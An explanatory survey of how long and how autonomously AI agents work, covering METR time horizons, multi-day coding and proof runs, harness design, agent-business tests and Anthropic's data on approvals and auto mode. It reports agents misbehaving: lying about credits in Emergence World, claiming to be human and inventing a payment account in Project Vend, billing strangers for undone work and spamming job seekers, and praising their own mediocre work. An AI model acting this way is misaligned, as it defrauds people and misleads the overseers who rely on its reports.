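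Some critics object that METR ignores the people who failed. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, and leaving that attempt out makes the task look too short. Kwa replies that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the failures raises horizons by 28–47%, so leaving them out makes horizons too short, the opposite of the error Barry describes. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

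None of these variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This is because if every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

The trend is fairly reliable, but estimates for individual models are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The revised tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours. With intervals this wide, it makes little sense to say that a new model has beaten the old record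 by 10%.

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics. METR has published some of its tasks, and without those Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from removing a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The January revision shows the same sensitivity to the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

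Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs with a curve that can bend, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

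This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new fits nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their plot of each AI's estimated ability, without conversion to human time, was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The chart may be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. But they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch. METR's update came out a month after their paper, and its new tasks extend into that range.

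### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the result. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa adds that AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overstate performance on real work.

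Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Kwa reports similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, which might suggest general growth. A critic writing at Transformer replies that many of these horizons rest on guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, so they share the weaknesses of METR's own figures. In some work, length may not predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

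The most direct comparison comes from AI companies' own work, on which OpenAI released data in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Results varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

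Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success. His ratios imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure uses documentation of the Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that the same models would score 33 and 41 times higher on METR's scale. He also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those use an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, so the smaller ratios are the fairer comparison. Naam derives both sets of horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion adds error.

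Even so, a gap of this size is good evidence against applying METR's hours directly to research inside an AI company, though it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. METR removes tasks that have confusing instructions or faulty grading, whereas real research includes vague requests and some that nobody could fulfil. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as one of the objections to his argument, would lower a company's success rate however good its models were.

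A model that completes a few tasks of several days does not necessarily have a time horizon of several days. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system may still fail half of the tasks that take two or three hours. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, a model with a horizon of 2.5 hours would succeed at about one in five tasks that take 24 hours, or three working days.

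Benchmark scores may also overstate how useful models are in workplaces other than AI labs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR does not claim that a model can take over every task shorter than its horizon. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a reliability of 98% or more. He also thinks that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to resolve.

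### Time horizon and the four properties

Time horizon comes closest to task horizon, the number of dependent decisions in a task. METR doesn't count a batch of short tasks as one long task, so its long tasks usually contain long chains of dependent decisions. If the 400 files in the database migration had nothing in common, for instance, migrating them would be a short task done 400 times. But METR measures human time, not the number of decisions. A programmer may spend six hours finding a bug and then fix it with a two-line change, while an agent that recognises the bug at once needs very few steps. Two tasks that take a human the same time may contain quite different numbers of decisions, so a horizon of 27 hours can't be converted into a number of decisions.

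We can't reliably infer an agent's running time from its time horizon. A faster server could halve the time an agent needs without changing its horizon. We also can't use the horizon to decide how long to leave an agent running, because METR doesn't report how long its agents took.

METR describes the method as a way to measure "autonomous capabilities". The agent gets no help during a run, so the score reflects what it can do alone. It doesn't reflect how much people allow it to do alone, which is the same for every model in the test. A company could require approval for every action by a model with a 27-hour horizon, and give a much weaker model full control of a mailbox. The test also can't measure how much a model would gain from occasional advice. Kwa notes that none of the tasks involve a conversation with a person, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year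 project alone or with a manager's feedback.

METR's measurement doesn't test self-evolution. The runs are independent, so an agent can't carry a lesson from one attempt to the next, and a frozen model can score as well as one that rewrites its own instructions. Some of the tasks consist of AI research, such as training a classifier, and success at those is evidence that a model could help build other AI systems, including its successors. Testing whether a model can improve itself would require different runs, in which an agent keeps its changes and then faces new tasks with them.

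## Agents kept running for hours, weeks or months

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep working for more than 30 hours. METR put the same model's 50% time horizon at about two hours. The two figures are easy to confuse but compatible, because the first is how long the agent runs and the second is based on how long tasks take skilled humans. Agents have since run for weeks.

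### The 30-hour runs

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* makes the claim in one sentence, which mentions "complex, multi-step tasks" but doesn't describe them, the harness or the success rate. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) adds that the model built an entire application in that time with minimal oversight, and that Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, had run for only seven hours. According to Osmani, one of the runs produced an 11,000-line program resembling Slack, the workplace chat service.

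Running time depends partly on how fast a model produces text, so going from seven hours to 30 in four months doesn't by itself show a big gain in ability. Suppose a job takes 3 million output tokens. It would take a little over 8 hours at 100 tokens a second and about 33 hours at 25 tokens a second. The slower run would attract more attention, even though the model and the finished program could be identical in both cases.

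One objection to the 30-hour figure is that anyone can make a weak model run that long by slowing it down. At one token every ten seconds, GPT-4 would take 30 hours to write about 10,800 tokens, roughly enough for a long short story. Defenders of the figure reply that it concerns coherence, which is a different ability from solving hard problems. A model might work through easy steps indefinitely without losing track and still fail at most problems that take a person more than ten minutes.

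This reply explains how a model with a two-hour horizon can do useful work for 30 hours. But the number of hours is still a poor measure of coherence, because the slowed-down GPT-4 would have very little to keep track of. To judge coherence, we need to know how much dependent work the agent did and whether the result was good. The 11,000-line program is better evidence than the 30 hours, although a line count doesn't show that the program worked.

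### The longest coding runs of 2026

Later reports contain more detail. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project and a detailed specification for a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, taking less time than Sonnet 4.5 and writing nearly three times as much code. Choi considers the result testable but not ready for production.

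Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents together for close to a week to build a web browser, and they wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system made 10 million tool calls and needed no intervention once it had started. In another experiment, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. The new version passed the automated tests but still needed careful review.

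The most thoroughly checked of these long runs took place in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to complete a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof contains 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians were already working on a Lean version.

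According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities and offered encouragement during the run but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising a different proof, confirms that the agents' proof is complete.

The figure of 11 days depends heavily on how many agents worked at once. The project used about six billion output tokens, or about 6,300 a second over 11 days. That equals the output of 63 agents each writing 100 tokens a second without a pause. One such agent would have needed 694 days. The agents themselves couldn't tell how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major component, Mazur's theorem, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

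| Run | Clock time | Output | How the result was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool (Codex) | About 25 hours | 30,000 lines | Tests and other automatic checks after each milestone |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Close to a week | Over 1 million lines | Tests, with a small rate of errors accepted |
| Framework migration (Cursor) | Over three weeks | 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions | Automatic tests, with human review still to come |
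| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | 11 days | 13 million lines | Lean and two independent checking programs |

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) doubts most reports of long unattended coding. Where he was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, he found that the agents hadn't done the work reliably and that their users hadn't noticed. He points to mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately puts small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them, which they often don't.

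Gorman's objection has some merit for the browser, because a million lines of code can pass a set of tests and still contain many faults the tests don't cover. Lin says Cursor expected imperfections and chose to tolerate them. When the system required every change to be correct, a single typing error could halt it as many agents rushed to fix it. The objection doesn't apply to the Fermat proof, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so an agent can't hide a gap by reporting success.

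Benchmarks now allow runs this long. On MirrorCode, a test in which agents write their own versions of existing programs, Epoch AI gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens. It needs both limits because with a time limit alone, the score would depend partly on the speed of the provider's servers.

### How a harness keeps the work going

No current context window could hold a week of work, so the project's state has to be stored elsewhere, and most harnesses use ordinary files. AI Engineer, a conference series, summarises one such design, which Anthropic published in November 2025. A first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. Every later session reads a progress file and continues from there. Anthropic's team stored the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite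 JSON than plain text.

Choi's agent worked from four files. The first contained the specification and a definition of "done". The second divided the work into milestones, with a check for each and an instruction to repair any failure before moving on. The third contained operating instructions, and the agent recorded its progress and decisions in the fourth.

A progress file should also record what didn't work. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) calls failed approaches the most important entries, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. Its main example is a program that calculates what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like. An entry for that project might note that a numerical method couldn't handle the equations and name its replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 built the program in a few days, and its results were within 1% of an established program's.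 The researcher restarted the agent several times during those days, so no single process ran throughout.

When the context window fills up, the harness can compact the history or start a new agent with a handoff file, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The new agent starts with a clear window but has only the information in the file. Osmani warns that each compaction removes detail from the goal, until the agent is doing something nobody asked for.

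The simplest complete version of all this is the Ralph loop, named after the character Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. The programmers Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised it. It is a short script that repeats these steps:

1. Pick the next unfinished task from a list.
2. Build a prompt from the task, the relevant background and any saved notes.
3. Call the agent.
4. Run tests or other checks.
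5. Add what happened to a progress file.
6. Mark the task as done, failed or blocked, and return to step 1.

The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, so it relies on files to carry information forward. Anthropic describes a variant of the loop for agents that stop too soon, sometimes with an excuse such as "It's getting late". Each time the agent stops, the loop sends a prompt asking whether it has really finished, up to 20 times in the example given. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in about 2,000 separate sessions. The running time of "the agent" on that project could be given in minutes or weeks, depending on whether one counts a single session or the whole project.

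Asking an agent whether it has finished works only if the agent judges its own work well, and Anthropic found that agents tend to praise mediocre work. Its engineers gave the checking to a second agent, which clicked through the finished program as a user would. In one comparison, they asked for a program for making video games. An agent working alone produced one that looked fine, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The version with separate planning and checking produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The checker also needed training, because at first it found real faults and then dismissed them as unimportant.

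Several agents on one project also need a way to divide the work. Lin first gave Cursor's agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. They spent so much time waiting for each other that 20 agents did the work of two or three, and they avoided anything difficult. The system improved when some agents only planned and others only carried out tasks. According to Anthropic, the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed in a similar way, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a shared graph that showed which theorems depended on which others, so an agent could see what to prove next.

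Much of this is familiar from ordinary software. Osmani recommends treating an agent like a server process that has to survive failures. If an agent crashes after reading 200 documents, it should resume from a saved checkpoint instead of starting over, just as a payroll system should.

| Part of the harness | Ordinary counterpart | What is different with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event log and checkpoints | A database's record of transactions | The new session must also understand why earlier decisions were made |
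| Fresh sessions | Restarting a server | The harness may discard a history that is still intact, because too much text makes the model worse |
| Ralph loop | A program that restarts a crashed process | The process may have stopped because it wrongly believed it had finished |
| Separate checker | Automatic tests | Another model may have to judge quality that no test can measure |

The ordinary engineering in the middle column is enough to keep a process running for months. The right column covers what is new, which is mostly whether the agent still interprets the job correctly and recognizes when it is finished. A long running time is therefore good evidence that the engineering works, but much weaker evidence about the model.

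### Operation with no end point

Some agents have no final product to deliver. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day. In each session, Claude Code works through faults and requests in eight software projects and proposes changes, which Holloran reviews before they take effect. Over five months, this schedule adds up to about 750 sessions, none of which has to run for long.

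Anthropic's Project Vend tested a more open-ended job. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and for about a day it insisted that it was a person and would deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

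Most of these mistakes have little to do with the length of the run. An agent that gives in to every request for a discount would do so in its first hour. The confusion about being human more plausibly resulted from long operation, but Anthropic couldn't fully explain it. Osmani notes that the second phase, with newer models and better cost-tracking tools, went much better.

Vending-Bench, released by Andon Labs in February 2025, is a repeatable test of long-running agents. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a full run uses more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that collapsed, typically after the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had closed and tried to report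 the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

Andon Labs found no clear correlation between when the context window filled up and when a run went wrong. A more likely cause is that the agent makes a small factual mistake and builds on it. For instance, an agent that wrongly believes an order has arrived will try to stock the machine with goods it doesn't have, and may then look for ever stranger explanations. Checking the stock might prevent this, but a bigger context window wouldn't.

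The successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. The best models of late 2025 finished with about $5,000. A related version has agents compete for customers. In all of these tests, the simulated months pass within hours, so they measure how well an agent handles many connected decisions but hardly test whether its process can keep running.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in real time and with real money. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and ran for 72 hours. They earned nothing and cost about $3,200, mostly in fees for using the models. One, based on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. (The organisers cancelled all the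 invoices.)

Almost all the agents also chose to sleep most of the time. One based on the model Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row, at least 55% of its 72-hour run. Any measure based on running time would count those hours as work. The fraud and spam had more to do with the instruction, which mentioned money but no limits, than with how long the agents ran.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

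*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested whole populations of agents in a simulated town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places, so agents can vote only at the town hall, for example. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents need energy to survive, and can pass new rules if 70% of the votes are in favour. The existing rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

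Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The copies differed only in the models behind the agents. They call the days "real-time" in one place and "simulated" in another, but the town's clock follows New York time.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Voting | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 18 |
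| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rapid violence and arson | Little | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | None | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, near deadlock | 12 |

Judged by survival and crime, the Claude town was the success, but it also had the most confirmed lies. There were 18, not counting 11 further deceptions that the agents had declared as experiments. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when the records showed that it still had some. A count of crimes would have missed these lies because agents committed crimes with special tools but lied in ordinary conversation.

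The length of the run can't explain all of these failures. The Grok population died out within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents never learned to cooperate, so they never had a working society that could decay. Akkil and colleagues find that the towns had diverged within the first week and that the general outcome was more or less fixed by then. This makes early monitoring more promising, but it also means much of what happened didn't take 15 days to show.

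They do argue for one kind of drift, in which agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude's agents committed no violations among themselves and only three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The difference for Grok is large, but it compares two towns rather than the same agents over time, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Agents running the same model also varied. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

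Akkil and colleagues repeated each setup several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but their figures come from one run of each. They also used cheaper models, not each company's best. The study is good evidence that a population of agents can behave very differently from a single agent in a short test. But they didn't vary the length of the run, so the results can't separate the effect of time from the effects of the model, the neighbours and the rules of the town.

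### Osmani's three meanings of "long-running"

Osmani separates three things that people call "long-running". Long-horizon reasoning means planning and acting over many dependent steps. Long-running execution means the agent's process runs for hours or days. Persistent agency means the agent keeps its identity from one task to the next, builds up memory and is always available. He thinks that real products usually combine the three, but that each poses different engineering problems.

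The cases strongly support separating long-horizon agents from long-running execution. The Muse agent ran for three days but was idle for most of that time. Vending-Bench requires a long series of connected decisions but takes only a few hours. The documentation for Plannotator, a tool for reviewing agents' work, makes the same distinction, saying that a chat left open overnight isn't a long task. A thousand unrelated summaries aren't a long task either, for the reason METR gives for not counting a batch of short tasks as a long one.

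The second meaning needs correcting because Osmani ties it to a process, while the Ralph loop works by ending one process and starting another. The C compiler took 2,000 sessions, and Holloran's agents stop five times a day. In these cases the attempt or operation continues across the stops, so a useful report would give its total length, the time agents spent working, and the number of agents. How often a person stepped in is a separate measure that belongs under autonomy.

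Persistent agency is the least clear of the three, because it combines several properties that an agent can have separately. Holloran's operation has lasted five months, but mainly the state of the projects carries over from one session to the next. The Fermat agents shared a graph that no single agent owned. In Emergence World, by contrast, agents kept their names, roles and memories throughout. On the twelfth day, a Claude agent in the mixed town published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls, citing four earlier papers by the town's residents. If persistent agency requires only such memory, it is the long-term memory that Chen and colleagues describe. If it also requires the agent to learn its user's preferences and act on them, it includes a mild form of self-evolution.

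OpenAI's plans for Codex combine long-running execution with autonomy. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, describes a mode that OpenAI was testing in August. The agent would keep working until the user puts it "to sleep", and would create follow-up tasks for itself from what it knows about the user. A loop and a few files could keep an agent running, and that wouldn't show that the model has lasting goals of its own. Creating its own tasks lets the agent decide what to work on, which is a much larger change in what people delegate to it.

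## How much autonomy people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much people already delegate to agents, using records of millions of everyday interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. On its API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude, it sees single tool calls but can't reliably tell which belong to the same job. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves, and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

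Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. This can't be measured directly, so the researchers counted minutes, approvals, interruptions and questions.

### How long a turn lasts

A turn starts when Claude Code begins work on a prompt and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

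The near-doubling therefore applies to a tiny share of use, since almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable. Anthropic argues that the longest turns reveal the most ambitious uses, and that a steady supply of new users, who give the agent less freedom, would keep the lower percentiles flat. Both points are plausible, but they mean the 45-minute figure is evidence about a few users' most ambitious projects, not about how most people work with the agent.

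Two later datasets contain longer turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them, about 69% of them from Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was almost an hour. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a newsletter by jellyfishresearch with data on how other companies use Claude Code, reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes and a median of one minute. The figures from the three datasets don't form a trend, because they come from different groups of users and the 94-minute figure includes time when the agent was idle.

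That idle time is a good reason to distrust turn length as a measure of autonomy. In a small sample of the longest turns, jellyfishresearch found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Turn length also depends on speed, as any running time does. Anthropic's faster mode for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, shortens turns without adding supervision. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

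The number of actions per prompt doesn't depend on speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports this number for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After controls for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model family and other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% from novice to expert (1.09⁴).

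The same study separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This split is more informative than a duration in minutes because it shows which part of the work people hand over. In sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions too, each prompt set off about 16 actions.

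### Why 42 minutes and five hours don't conflict

When Anthropic compared its results with METR's, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes, while METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. As with the 30-hour runs, one figure is the agent's running time and the other is how long the work would take a person. Anthropic's turns also come from real projects, where users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions. If Claude Code worked seven times as fast as a person, it would take about 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person nearly five hours, so both figures could describe the same task.

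Anthropic nevertheless infers a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison with METR doesn't support this, since a 42-minute turn may already be close to the limit of what the model can do. Short turns may also come from small requests, such as a new variable name that takes 45 seconds, rather than from people limiting the agent's autonomy.

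Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But better models could explain both changes, even if there was no unused autonomy at the start.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users could switch the prompts off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

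Experienced users trust the agent more, but they also stop it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in how they supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

The averages fit this explanation but don't establish it. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on automatic approval without interruption, and users interrupt 15% of the turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is still 9% (0.6 × 15%), even though nobody on automatic approval intervened. A breakdown of interruptions by approval setting would show whether users on automatic approval do intervene. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

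Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct an agent. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after another 45.7%, often by correcting the result or reporting a failure.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues, however, report that agents rarely stop to ask. Both findings can be true if, for example, the agent asks in one turn in ten, which is rare but still more often than users who interrupt one turn in twenty. Asking often doesn't prove good judgement, since the agent may ask needless questions and fail to ask when it should.

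In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with "auto mode" as the default for most subscribers. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users overlook dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands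 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic benefits commercially if its agent interrupts people less. The difference is still large, and suggests that a person can approve every action while deciding almost nothing. People do pay attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented to them. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for overseeing coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

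Giving an agent more autonomy therefore doesn't have to mean weaker control. In auto mode the agent acts with less human involvement, but in the experiment this mode also stopped far more of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The experiment supports not requiring approval of every action, but it doesn't show that people who use automatic approval monitor the agent well.

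### Why the model alone doesn't determine autonomy

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. Any one of them can change it while the other two stay the same. A model that asks more questions acts alone for shorter stretches. A user can switch off the approval prompts halfway through a project. Under the product's new default, new sessions from 14 August began without the usual prompts for many people who had never chosen a setting.

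Anthropic's statistical argument for the same conclusion is weaker. Anthropic notes that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, and argues that they should have jumped with each release if the models' ability were the only cause. But people may need weeks to learn what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps. jellyfishresearch did see a jump with Claude Opus 4.7, when the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90.

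Even without that argument, a test of the model before release can't establish how autonomously it will operate afterwards if users and settings matter this much. Someone has to measure that in use, and Anthropic can do so fully only for its own product.

### Scales of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, compares four scales of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what the agent does. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grades whether a person must approve an action, can stop it, or isn't involved. These scales are easy to confuse. For example, Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for a fairly passive AI that helps only when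 asked, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user who advises a fairly independent agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper's five levels depend on who plans the work, when the agent turns to the user, and how the user can intervene.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
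|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | Before it carries out anything it suggests | Control the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Often, as they divide the work | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | When it needs knowledge or preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent | Only when it can't proceed alone or an action is consequential | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
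| L5 | Observer | The agent | Never | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one handle a simple task alone. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after adding, say, a tool that can alter a database.

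Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. Their "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person:

- A.0: the system acts only as the principal dictates;
- A.1: it automates a single task and does the rest under direct oversight;
- A.2: it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control;
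- A.3: it does most tasks independently and needs the principal's input for critical decisions;
- A.4: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them;
- A.5: it does all tasks without oversight or control.

They grade three other properties separately, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy (E) combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" (people carry out what the agent proposes) or physical. Goal complexity (GC) rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and sequence. Generality (G) is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

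The separate grades are useful because systems with the same autonomy grade can differ on all the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give A.3 to both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo gets E.1, GC.2 and G.1 because it can only play Go, while Claude gets E.3, GC.4 and G.3.

### One agent under two settings

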